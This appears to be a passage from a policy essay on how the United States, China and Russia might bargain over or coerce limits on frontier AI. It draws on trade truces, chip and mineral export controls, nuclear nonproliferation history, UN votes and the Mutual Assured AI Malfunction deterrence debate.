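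Reliable mineral supplies would help American companies make semiconductors, but would mostly preserve the present balance in AI. Their value as a bargaining tool may also decline as American buyers find other sources. Research on the 2018–19 trade conflict, reported in Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026), found that affected firms took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier. A two-month suspension gives buyers little reason to stop looking. If Beijing wants to trade minerals for an AI limit, it will probably get more for them now than in several years.

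Tariffs are safer to trade because they barely affect AI. The truce that Trump and Xi reached in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 was due to lapse on 10 November 2026, but the two governments extended it to 10 January 2027. Measures that could return on that date include Chinese controls on rare earths, an extra 24% tariff on American goods and sanctions on some American companies, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026). The governments are also discussing reciprocal tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that most of these goods are non-sensitive, such as food and holiday decorations.

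Farm purchases have even less effect on AI, and Trump wants them. He told Xi in Shenzhen he would ask him to do more for American farmers. ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that Bessent said China was on track to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but was behind on other farm products. China also agreed in September to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028.

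Soybean purchases would poorly compensate Washington for a capability limit, because the money would go to farmers while the limit would constrain AI companies and the armed forces. A president could reasonably accept the purchases in return for a modest reporting rule, but would find it much harder to defend them as compensation for losing the American lead in AI.

### Taiwan and Ukraine

The United States has not yet approved a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan that includes Patriot air-defence missiles. Trump said in May that the package could be a bargaining chip with China, according to NDTV's *Taiwan 'Urgently Needs' $14 Billion US Arms, Says Deal 'Up To' Trump*. ChinaTechNews.com's *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026) reports that Beijing is believed to have threatened to cancel the September summit if Washington approved it.

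Trump could postpone the arms sale to Taiwan as part of an AI deal and approve it if China cheated, but Taiwan would have gone without the weapons in the meantime. It would also be hard to tell what Washington had given up. Boston 25 News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* reports that arms deliveries may be late because American factories cannot produce enough, so Beijing might make a concession in return for a delay that would have happened anyway.

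Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, so a concession that made a Chinese takeover more likely could affect the AI balance far more than any sale of H200s. Even a change in how Washington words its Taiwan policy would be contentious. Xinhua reported after Shenzhen that Trump had told Xi the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. That is long-standing American policy, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Says US Does Not Support Taiwan Independence* points out, but Beijing wants Washington to oppose independence outright. Taiwan also has strong support in Congress, so adding it to an AI deal would bring in many of the opponents Sebenius warns about.

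Sanctions relief is the obvious thing to offer Russia in exchange for AI limits. American officials have suggested reopening trade with Russia as an incentive to end the war in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). If Washington used the same relief to secure an AI limit, it would have less to offer for a ceasefire, and it would gain little because Russia has so little frontier AI to limit. Relief that excluded advanced chips would hardly change the AI balance, but it could give Moscow more money for the war. Ukraine and European governments would then have good reason to oppose an AI agreement that they might otherwise support.

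### Whether the trade talks should carry an AI treaty

An opinion article in the South China Morning Post argued that the United States and China should use the momentum of their trade talks in 2025, after they had temporarily cut their tariffs. It argued that if they could cooperate on trade, they could also negotiate an AI safety treaty. The treaty would restrict development only if models came close to posing a global threat, and a network of safety institutes that included China would judge when they had. The two countries would enforce the treaty through shared rules on computing power, which would replace the controls that Washington now imposes alone.

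The conditional design would make the treaty easier to sign, because neither state would have to slow down immediately. But if the condition were met, the treaty could still hurt one state more than the other. The article does not propose compensating that state or explicitly exchanging tariffs for AI limits, but a trade deal could provide the compensation. The same officials already handle both trade and AI, and Bessent said in September that he and Vice Premier He Lifeng had explored "a bigger deal" instead of a series of small ones. The truce also gives them a deadline, after which some tariffs and controls can return if they do nothing, although they have already moved that deadline once.

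Writing for Brookings in July 2026, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander took the opposite view. They argued that AI talks should be a regular exchange between technical experts, with export controls on a separate track. They rejected letting China have more powerful chips in return for restrictions on its open-source models, and warned that Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its AI industry. They added that Americans who want tighter chip controls can still support safety talks, as long as the talks don't put those controls at risk.

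Their approach borrows the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Under it, neither country makes its own safety measures conditional on the other's. Each shares what it knows about testing models and preventing misuse, then does what it thinks best. This avoids the problem of dividing the gains, but it can produce only the restraint each state would choose anyway. It offers no way to persuade a government to accept a capability limit that would leave it worse off.

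Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, takes a position between the two. He wants to keep export controls out of the dialogue, but wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development in return for modest constraints on American capabilities. States can bargain over AI limits without including chips in the deal, as long as the limits offer each side enough.

China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), an essay by the student Charlie Andrade, gives another reason for starting with AI alone. He argues that tariffs failed to pull American companies out of China partly because firms could reroute their trade, whereas only about two dozen laboratories work at the frontier of AI. Governments could agree with these laboratories on how to measure dangerous capabilities before deciding what to restrict. The argument is convincing for common tests but weaker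 for limits on development, because having few laboratories makes a rule easier to apply without making an unequal rule more attractive.

Events in November fit parts of both views. The new chip rule did not stop Trump and Xi from reaching their understanding on military AI in Shenzhen, so talks about rules of conduct can survive a dispute over chips. But China's complaint about the rule shows that Beijing links the two subjects. A capability limit would probably depend on chips even if neither side mentioned them, because China would be very unlikely to agree to freeze its training runs while Washington could still tighten Chinese access to compute.

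Negotiators should therefore keep the incident channel and rules on nuclear command out of the trade talks, because both countries can accept them without concessions in return. Offering concessions is more promising for a capability limit that one state rejects only because it would lose too much. This works best if the concession adds little to the recipient's AI capability and the US president can deliver it without new legislation. Each side should also be able to stop carrying out its part of the deal about as quickly as the other. If the United States delivered all the promised chips in the first month in return for two years of Chinese restraint, China would have less reason to comply after that.

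### Signs that a linked deal is unravelling

Shorter renewals are an early warning. China suspended its minerals ban for a year in 2025 but for only two months in November 2026. It may have wanted the suspension to expire on the same date as the rest of the truce, so a return to longer extensions after January would be reassuring. Another two-month extension would suggest that each side wanted to be able to carry out its threat at short notice.

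Partial delivery is more serious because it gives the other state a reason to withhold its own part. American officials already complain that China has not met all its promises on farm purchases and rare earths. If those promises were part of an AI deal, Washington could cite a shortfall in sorghum purchases as grounds for resuming a banned training run. Drafters can prevent this by stating which AI obligations, if any, a missed purchase would suspend.

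New pressure outside the agreement can also reduce its value. On 25 November, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity. Five days later, Beijing announced export controls on certain legged robots. Reuters' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* describes the controls as a possible sign that Beijing will use its hold on robot supply chains as leverage. If a state promises to lower one tariff and then imposes another, its partner will ask for a larger concession next time or stop keeping its side of the deal.

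Negotiators should also watch whether the leaders can still deliver what they promised. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute expects Congress to pass bills restricting chip exports in the coming months, according to Fakti.bg's *Expert*. If those bills removed the president's power to grant licences, he could no longer offer chips or rented compute in exchange for an AI limit. Beijing would also have reason to expect the restrictions to last for decades, as the Jackson–Vanik trade restrictions did.

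## Whether reluctant states could be coerced into joining

If no offer persuades a state to accept an AI limit, other states may try threats. Either the United States or China could threaten the other, or the two could agree on a limit and then threaten everyone else. These cases should be considered separately, because a threat that works on a small country that imports all its chips may fail against a nuclear power with its own chip factories.

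### What makes a threat work

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which tries to stop a state from acting, from compellence, which tries to make it act. Compellence is usually harder because the state has to change course publicly, often by a deadline, whereas a deterred state does nothing and can claim it never planned to act. The United States and China are already training frontier models, so forcing either to accept a capability limit would be compellence.

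Schelling also argued that a threat needs a promise to go with it, because the target must believe that complying will spare it the punishment. Let *C* be the cost of complying, *S* the harm the punishment would do, *p* the chance of punishment if the target refuses and *q* the chance of punishment even if it complies. Refusing costs the target *p* × *S* on average, and complying costs *C* + *q* × *S*. The target therefore complies when:

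*C* < (*p* − *q*) × *S*

The table uses a compliance cost of 10 units and a punishment of 30.

| Chance of punishment after refusal (*p*) | Chance even after compliance (*q*) | (*p* − *q*) × 30 | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 6 | Refuses |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 12 | Complies |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 6 | Refuses |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 9 | Refuses |

In the last row, punishment after refusal is almost certain, but the target still refuses because it would probably be punished even if it joined. Lowering *q* by 0.1 helps exactly as much as raising *p* by 0.1 and is less likely to start a war.

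The United States has a poor record of offering this assurance. CNAS (2019), an American think tank, points out that sanctions on Iraq stayed in place after it dismantled its weapons programmes following the 1991 Gulf War. CNAS adds that Washington abandoned its 1994 agreement with North Korea, which had frozen the country's plutonium programme for eight years. North Korea had by then started a secret enrichment programme, but only after the United States had failed to keep its side of the deal. In 2018, President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement his predecessor had made with Iran. Beijing has to consider whether the next American president would keep any promise this one makes.

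Complying with an AI limit could itself raise *q*, because a state that has stopped training new models and opened its data centres to inspectors is less able to resist the next demand. If this raises *q* from 0.1 to 0.3, the target in the second row moves to the third row and refuses.

A coercer can also make giving in less damaging for the target. Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that states caught working on nuclear weapons are more likely to stop if they can deny having broken the rules, because their leaders then avoid the political penalty for backing down. Such denials are possible because nuclear technology also has civilian uses, as do AI chips. A government under pressure to end a training run could say it had always intended the data centre for hospitals and banks, though a public ultimatum would make this harder. If the denial cut *C*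 from 10 to 5, even the target in the first row would comply.

### Leaving a state worse off outside

In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber described a form of pressure that needs no explicit threat. Powerful states can set up an arrangement that benefits them and leaves outsiders worse off than before. The outsiders then join, even though they would have preferred that the arrangement never existed. Gruber's examples include Mexico, which stood to lose trade and investment to Canada after the United States and Canada signed a free trade agreement in 1988. Mexican leaders then sought a deal, which became the North American Free Trade Agreement.

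Suppose a country values a world without AI limits at 10 units. The United States and China agree on a limit and stop selling AI chips to non-members, which makes staying out worth 4 to the country and joining worth 6. It joins, and is 4 units worse off than before the agreement. The two powers do not have to convince the country that they would carry out a punishment that also hurts them, because they prefer the new arrangement whether or not the country joins.

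Gruber's mechanism works only if the founders gain from the arrangement while the reluctant state stays outside. Neither Washington nor Beijing would gain much by capping its own companies while the other's carried on, so neither can use the mechanism to draw in the other. Together they could draw in almost any other state. Scher and colleagues guess that a halt binding only the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years before the next closest country caught up. That would give the two some time to bring others in, but they could not leave them out indefinitely.

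### The record of military threats

The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied whether nuclear weapons help a state compel others, first in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) and then in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book. They used 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one or more states demanded a change and threatened force. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the threatening state did not have to use force.

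| Comparison | Success with the nuclear advantage | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed states against all others | 20% | 32% |
| States that had nuclear weapons when their target had none, against all others | 16% | 33% |
| Nuclear-armed states against others, with other factors held constant | 29% | 41% |

With other factors held constant, the difference was too small to rule out chance. The results therefore don't show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, but they also give no evidence that the weapons help. Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation is that a nuclear attack would bring sanctions and isolation on the attacker, whose survival is usually not at stake. Nuclear weapons are also poorly suited to seizing things intact. In 1979, Iran refused to release its American hostages and Vietnam refused to leave Cambodia, even though the United States and China had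 nuclear weapons.

Taking on harder cases doesn't seem to explain why nuclear powers fail more often. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that only 51% of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, which targets usually care about most, compared with 72% of other states' demands.

A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva raised a better objection, which is that success rates do not measure bargaining power. If strong states demand 90% of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30%, and both succeed half the time, their success rates are equal, but the strong states get 45% on average and the weak ones 15%. So even if China refused an American demand to stop all frontier training, the United States might still be able to force a smaller concession.

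Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, object that most of these episodes had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. They found only ten cases since 1945 in which a state demanded a change and explicitly or tacitly threatened to use a nuclear weapon. Three plausibly succeeded: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. With so few cases, reclassifying one disputed case would change the success rate by ten percentage points.

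Their explanation of when threats work is more useful for AI than the rate. States that expect a nuclear threat can back out of a dispute early, so those that stay in are usually determined. The outcome then depends on what each side learns about the other's resolve during the crisis. A surprise threat, as the atomic bomb was to Japan, is different because the target did not consider it when it chose to fight.

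China has built its AI industry despite knowing about American military power for decades, so old threats are unlikely to stop it now. A sudden AI advance that let one country disable the other's networks could come as a surprise, and might give the country that had it some of the leverage Washington had in 1945. But China could be the more determined side. If its government believed the United States was months from permanent dominance, it would have far more at stake than states usually do when they make threats to force another state to act.

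### Sanctions against nuclear programmes

Economic sanctions are a closer parallel to chip controls. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, studied American pressure on nuclear weapons programmes using worldwide data from 1950 to 2000. Sanctions rarely stopped a programme once it had begun. In his later book, *Stopping the Bomb*, Miller counted three successes in 22 cases, according to reviews by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019).

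That count leaves out the states that sanctions deterred from starting. In the mid-1970s, Congress made the threat of sanctions credible by passing laws that tied American aid to nuclear restraint. Miller found that states that depended heavily on the United States for trade, aid or military protection then became less likely to start a weapons programme. The few states that still started one were mostly isolated regimes with little to lose from sanctions. South Korea and Taiwan had started before the laws passed, without expecting sanctions, and both gave up their programmes.

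It is hard to tell how much of this was due to sanctions. Julia Macdonald, one of the reviewers, notes that the main exporters of nuclear technology also began restricting their sales in the 1970s. Matthew Fuhrmann adds that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970, only a few years before the change in American law, so it may account for part of the decline.

Another reviewer, Andrew Coe, disputes Miller's view that rewards work less well than sanctions. France and Pakistan carried on despite American offers, but Coe says they expected to receive the benefits whether or not they stopped. Neither a reward nor a punishment gives a state a reason to comply if it will come whatever the state does.

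Miller's findings suggest that China would be hard to coerce, because it already has a large AI programme and depends on the United States far less than Taiwan or South Korea did in the 1970s. Most other countries have no frontier AI programme and would need foreign chips to start one, so they resemble the states that sanctions deterred.

### How two superpowers policed everyone else

Despite their rivalry, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons. In their 2015 article *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman argue that most states accepted the NPT willingly, because they preferred a world in which few countries had the bomb, and that the superpowers coerced the few that did not. They found support for this theory in data on how each superpower reacted when states failed to join the treaty or broke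 it. The theory implies that the regime has substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

Coercion on this scale is worthwhile only if there are few holdouts. Suppose the regime is worth 10 units to each superpower, and policing one holdout costs 2 units. A superpower acting alone would break even with five holdouts, and two splitting the cost equally would break even with ten. If 30 countries refused to join, policing them would cost more than the regime is worth in either case.

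Relative power gave the superpowers another reason to act together. In his review of Miller's book, Coe explains that if the United States had let its allies build nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would have let its allies do the same. Neither superpower would have gained much on the other, and both would have lost influence over their allies. By enforcing the same rule on everyone, they avoided that loss and kept the balance between them roughly as it was.

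The historian Leopoldo Nuti, in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), doubts Coe and Vaynman's claim that trouble with newly nuclear allies brought the superpowers together. He thinks Moscow worried mainly about West Germany, and that both superpowers wanted to stabilise Europe once each could devastate the other. If Nuti is right, cooperation against third countries followed from a wider accommodation between the rivals, which Washington and Beijing have not yet reached. Macdonald asks in the same forum whether a rising power such as China would want to enforce nonproliferation with the United States.

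Material power also helped the United States limit nuclear proliferation. Bell et al. (2023) list it first among the foundations of American success, and count collaboration with the Soviet Union among the methods. Material power and a rival's cooperation would be even more effective for AI in one respect, because so few companies can make advanced chips. If the United States, China and the countries that host these companies all refused to supply a state that would not join, it would struggle to train a frontier model.

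But countries may want advanced AI more than they wanted nuclear weapons. Most governments saw little use for nuclear weapons, and the NPT let them keep nuclear power. Frontier AI could raise incomes and improve medicine as well as strengthen armies. If a limit cut other countries off from those benefits, more of them would refuse to join, and the limit would be harder to enforce. To avoid this, the two powers would have to let members use existing models and buy chips for permitted work.

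### Chip controls as pressure on China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls probably explain much of the seven-to-one American advantage in compute, since Huawei makes far too few chips to replace those that China cannot buy from Nvidia.

Nobody can measure the exact effect of the chip export controls, because we cannot observe how many chips China would have bought without them. Smuggling has weakened the controls. They may have kept Chinese models from catching up, but they have not stopped Chinese laboratories from competing.

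Four years after the controls began, they have not compelled Beijing to accept any known limit on its training runs, chips or models. This is weak evidence that pressure cannot work, though, because Washington has never clearly told Beijing which AI limit would end the controls. It imposed them to deny China military technology and keep an American lead, and would still want both if China signed an agreement. China would therefore be almost as likely to face the controls if it complied as if it refused (in Schelling's terms, *q* is almost as high as *p*), so they give it hardly any reason to comply, however much they hurt.

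The United States would struggle to fix this, because relief large enough to give China a real choice would also reduce the American advantage in compute. A smaller reward, such as easier access to rented chips, would persuade China to accept only a smaller limit.

The controls have also given China a stronger reason to make its own chips. Beijing's limits on H200 imports suggest that it values independence from American suppliers more than quick access to compute. Chinese policy had favoured domestic chips long before 2022, but the controls made depending on foreign suppliers look more dangerous.

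American pressure on China weakens as China makes more of its own chips. In the second row of the table above, the target complies because refusing carries an expected loss of (0.5 − 0.1) × 30 = 12, which is more than the 10 it would lose by complying. If domestic chips cut the harm of the punishment from 30 to 25, the two losses are equal, and below 25 the target refuses. Huawei is still years behind Nvidia, so this leverage will not disappear soon. But if the Chinese government expects to need American chips less each year, it has good reason to wait.

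### Mineral controls as pressure on the United States

China has had more visible success in putting pressure on the United States. In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for several rare earths, and shortages soon interrupted car production abroad. The United States retaliated in May by restricting sales of chip-design software to China. After talks in London in June, China agreed to approve more shipments and the United States lifted the software restrictions.

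The pattern recurred that autumn. In late September, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. China announced much broader rare-earth controls in October, and Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. When he and Xi met in Busan at the end of the month, they agreed to suspend the American ownership rule and China's October controls for a year.

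So China has used its minerals to make the United States suspend an export restriction. The assurance was credible in both exchanges because each side could see the other lift its measures and could quickly restore its own. But suspending a one-month-old rule is a much smaller concession than capping the country's most valuable technology, and the United States had pressure of its own to apply.

China might at best use a threat to cut off minerals to get notice of large American training runs or to slow the next round of chip controls. The threat would probably not make the United States cap its models. The harm from a cutoff would fade as American buyers found other suppliers, while a capability limit could permanently end the American lead.

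China might use military threats instead if it thought the United States was about to gain overwhelming power. Scher and Thiergart assume this would work in their scenario, where China threatens war and wins the right to monitor an American slowdown. The record of military threats suggests it usually wouldn't, though no past case involved a nuclear power that thought a rival's technology would soon make it helpless.

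### Threatening to disable a rival's project

RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025), an opinion piece by the AI safety researcher Jason Hausenloy, proposes a US–China deal against superintelligence and claims that Washington could enforce it alone by threatening cyberattacks on data centres that broke the rules. Hausenloy thinks the threat may never be necessary, because many Chinese academics already fear the technology. He doesn't discuss how China would respond. China has capable hackers, and the United States has far more data centres to protect.

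*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), starts from the fact that both sides can make this threat. It argues that if a state saw a rival making a bid for dominance through superintelligence, it would try to disable the project before it succeeded, by covert sabotage, cyberattack or, as a last resort, physical attack. If every major power knows this, none has much reason to make such a bid. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

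Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not urging anyone to attack. They contrast MAIM with calls for one country to win a monopoly on superintelligence, and think careful management could discourage dangerous projects and prevent escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also presents MAIM as an alternative to racing, because mutual deterrence would slow both sides.

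MAIM would be easier to sustain than a threat that forced a state to sign a treaty, because each side would only have to refrain from an extreme step. This advantage shrinks as AI improves. If a state is already running the projects its rival fears, demanding that it stop is compellence, which is harder than deterrence.

Researchers at RAND and MIRI have questioned whether the conditions for deterrence exist. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that the nuclear comparison is misleading. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM it has to judge that a rival is getting too close to a breakthrough and attack first. It may misjudge how close the rival is, fail to disable a project spread over many sites, or start a war. David Abecassis of MIRI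 argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence works only if both sides know which red lines would trigger a response and can see when someone is approaching one. The point at which AI takes over AI research is unclear and would be hard for outsiders to observe, and once they noticed it they might have little time to act.

Detection matters because even fairly accurate spying could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a rival makes a bid for dominance in 5 years out of 100. Spies detect 80% of these bids, but also report a bid in 10% of the other years. Over the century they would report 4 real bids and about 9.5 false ones, so about 70% of alarms would be false. If MAIM made real bids rarer, that share would be even higher. A state attacked because of a false alarm would also learn that restraint does not protect it.

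In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that critics ask for more certainty than deterrence needs. Large AI projects employ many people and use huge data centres, so they are hard to hide from intelligence agencies. Nuclear powers have deterred each other for decades without spelling out every red line, and governments can clarify the most important ones through talks. States also have many options short of open attack, which lets them signal concern before a crisis becomes uncontrollable.

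The reply is convincing about large projects that everyone already knows about, but less convincing about progress inside them. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether a new algorithm has just made its models much better. Better security would also make the problem worse. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

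An accident like the Hugging Face break-in would be more dangerous if both countries were threatening to sabotage each other's projects, so governments that rely on MAIM need a working incident channel more than those that don't. They would also need some of the inspections a treaty would require, because a state that can show it has not crossed a red line is less likely to become a target.

### How coercion changes relative power

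The evidence is strongest that joint pressure by the United States and China would work on countries that have no frontier programme yet and depend on foreign chips. There is little reason to think that either power could force a capability limit on the other. Each can win narrower concessions when the demand is easy to meet and the pressure stops as soon as the other side complies. Deterrence might stop an open bid for dominance, but it is untested and failure would be dangerous.

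Coercion also shifts relative power, which a negotiated limit is supposed to avoid. Suppose American threats made China accept a limit that reduced its power by 10 units and increased US power by 6. China would comply to avoid something worse, but the gap between them would move 16 units in Washington's favour compared with having no threat and no limit. Beijing would keep to the limit only while the threat lasted. It would have strong reasons to build its own chips, hide some of its compute and leave once it could bear the punishment. A coerced limit therefore needs more inspection than one both sides want.

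MAIM could favour the state that is behind, because the leader reaches any red line first and has to stop there while its rival catches up. But a leader that could protect its own project and still sabotage its rival's would increase its lead.

If the United States and China jointly coerced other countries, the balance between the two would stay roughly the same, while the gap between them and everyone else would widen. The coercion would still be somewhat harder on the United States, because more of the countries with advanced AI companies or chip factories are its allies. It would have to put more pressure on them and would lose more of their help. If it exempted Britain or Japan to avoid this, China would want exemptions for its own partners, as Coe expected of the Soviet Union. Negotiators should therefore count the compute of each power's close partners along with its own when judging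 whether a limit preserves the balance.

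## Whether Russia and other states must join

If the United States and China agreed on an AI limit, about 190 other states could still ignore it. How much this matters depends on what the limit controls. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons would achieve much less without Russia, which has the largest arsenal. But a cap on frontier training could work for a while without Russia, because it has too little compute to exceed the cap.

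### How many states each limit needs

| Limit | States it needs at the start | Effect if Russia stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | United States and China | Little, except in an incident involving Russia |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Ideally every nuclear power | An automated Russian system could start a war by mistake |
| Rules on autonomous weapons | States that might fight each other | Russia's opponents would fight at a disadvantage |
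| Cap on frontier training | United States, China and the countries that make chips | Little until Russia gets enough chips |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Every state able to train or steal one | One Russian release could defeat the ban |

Taiwan makes nearly all of the leading AI chips, but its membership in an agreement would be awkward because it is not in the United Nations and Beijing does not accept it as a state. Washington would probably have to arrange monitoring of Taiwanese factories separately.

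### What Russia can offer or withhold

Russia's nuclear arsenal gives it a strong claim to join talks on AI and nuclear weapons. The arsenal gives it less influence over a cap on AI training, because nuclear threats have rarely made states change their policies. Russia's most reasonable demand would be a promise that neither the United States nor China will use AI to hunt its missile submarines or intercept its warheads.

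Russia can also veto any binding resolution of the UN Security Council. If an AI treaty relied on the Council to punish violations, Russia could protect a violator, including itself. The United States and China have the same veto, so drafters would do better to let each party suspend its own obligations if another party breaches the treaty.

Russia's ties with China matter most for compute. American rules restrict Russian companies' ability to buy or rent advanced chips, which leaves China as an obvious supplier. Beijing could therefore have more influence than Washington over whether Russia undermines a training cap.

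Russia presents itself as a partner in AI rather than a customer. At the November summit in Shenzhen, Putin said he was ready to share Russia's expertise with countries in the region, DNA India reported. He wanted cooperation to respect national sovereignty and protect data, according to Life.ru's *Россия добилась одобрения проекта резолюции по ИИ в комитете Генассамблеи ООН*. The offer may appeal to governments that dislike depending on American companies, but it doesn't commit Russia to any limits on AI.

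### How the three powers have voted

The UN published the results of the first vote on autonomous weapons in *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, and the results of three 2025 votes in *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The last row of the table covers a Russian draft on civilian AI.

| Year | Subject | For, against, abstaining | United States | China | Russia |
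|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Autonomous weapons, in committee | 164, 5, 8 | For | Abstained | Against |
| 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164, 6, 7 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| 2025 | Military AI | 167, 5, 5 | Against | For or absent | Against |
| 2025 | AI in nuclear command | 118, 9, 44 | Against | Not against | Against |
| 2026 | Civilian AI, in committee | 79, 57, 42 | Objected | For | For |

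Between 2023 and 2025, the United States moved from supporting a resolution on autonomous weapons to joining Russia in opposing one, while China took neither side.

A government can vote against the Assembly's resolution on nuclear command and still support human control. The resolution demanded human control over nuclear command systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, although all three had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear use. A government may object to the wording, or to other states telling it how to run its nuclear forces. Russia's vote is harder to interpret because Russia has not joined the Biden–Xi statement on human control. Asking Russia to join that statement during the three-power nuclear dialogue would be a better test of its position.

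On autonomous weapons, Russia has preferred a forum where it can block agreement. Explaining its 2023 vote on a resolution on them, Russia said the resolution would undermine work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop a deal. Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) that Russia blocked the agenda at their conference in Geneva on 16 November 2026 in a dispute over observers. Five days later, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The parties instead agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding.

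EU diplomats said that, besides Russia, the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel opposed binding rules, according to Vzglyad's *ООН отложила переговоры о регулировании боевых роботов с ИИ до 2028 года* (2026), a Russian report citing Politico. Russia openly obstructed the talks, so the other six did not have to block them.

A few days later, a UN committee approved Russia's own draft. According to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), states would oppose a monopoly on AI by a few countries and companies and widen developing countries' access to the technology, but the draft would not cover military uses. China, India, Brazil, Egypt and Iran voted for it, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). Russian officials counted 42 abstentions, but EconoTimes' *UN committee approves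 AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47, citing the UN. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

These positions fit Russia's place behind the leading countries in AI. Wider access to civilian AI would help Russia, while rules on autonomous weapons could restrict systems it might use in Ukraine. Russia would probably accept a limit that slowed the leading countries without restricting its own forces.

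### What the nuclear talks show about adding a third party

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. Trump wants a replacement that includes China. But China has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, counting retired ones. Beijing therefore has less motivation to accept limits, The Straits Times reports.

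New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Extending the same ceiling to China would let it expand its arsenal, and the United States would then face two rivals with up to 3,100 warheads combined. A freeze at present levels would leave China with about an eighth as many warheads as either of the others.

A third party can also make the original two parties' demands impossible to reconcile. Suppose Washington wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined, in case it has to fight both, while Moscow insists on equality with Washington. If Russia has 5,000 and China 600, Washington wants 5,600. Moscow then wants 5,600 too, which raises Washington's demand to 6,200. No set of numbers satisfies both unless China has no warheads. One of them has to accept less. Washington might do so if it decides that it can deter both rivals without matching their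 combined total.

The three powers have agreed only to hold a dialogue, and earlier dialogues broke down. But American and Chinese officials met quietly this year to discuss American claims that China had resumed nuclear testing, according to the Arms Control Association.

AI differs from nuclear weapons in three ways that weaken the comparison. First, Russia has too little compute to upset a US–China formula. If the United States has 70 units of compute, China 10 and Russia less than one, counting Russia's units with China's hardly changes the American advantage. Second, China has more to gain from limiting AI than from limiting warheads, because a few hundred warheads that can survive an attack may deter a much larger nuclear power, but a seventh of the American compute offers no comparable protection. Third, a frontier model can be copied, unlike a warhead, so Russia could acquire one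 by stealing a file.

### How a state outside the deal can catch up

A free rider benefits from other states' restraint without restraining itself. If the United States and China paused while the best laboratory elsewhere was 18 months behind, that laboratory would reach their level in 18 months at its old pace. If the two powers needed two months to restart, they would have to decide by month 16 whether to continue the pause. The laboratory might take longer to catch up because it would have less new research to copy, or less time if it hired researchers from the paused laboratories.

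Some arms limits can last even if some states refuse to join. In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. France and China refused to sign, and France tested above ground until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty held because neither country could overturn the balance between the superpowers.

The 1987 INF Treaty fared worse. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, while China remained free to build them and built many. The United States withdrew in 2019, formally because Russia had cheated, but Trump had also complained that China was not bound by the treaty. A country outside a treaty endangers it when a member has to plan for a war against that country. In AI, Russia is closer to France in 1963 than to China in 2019, as long as it lacks chips and copied models.

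### *The Closing Window* and the number of states to bind

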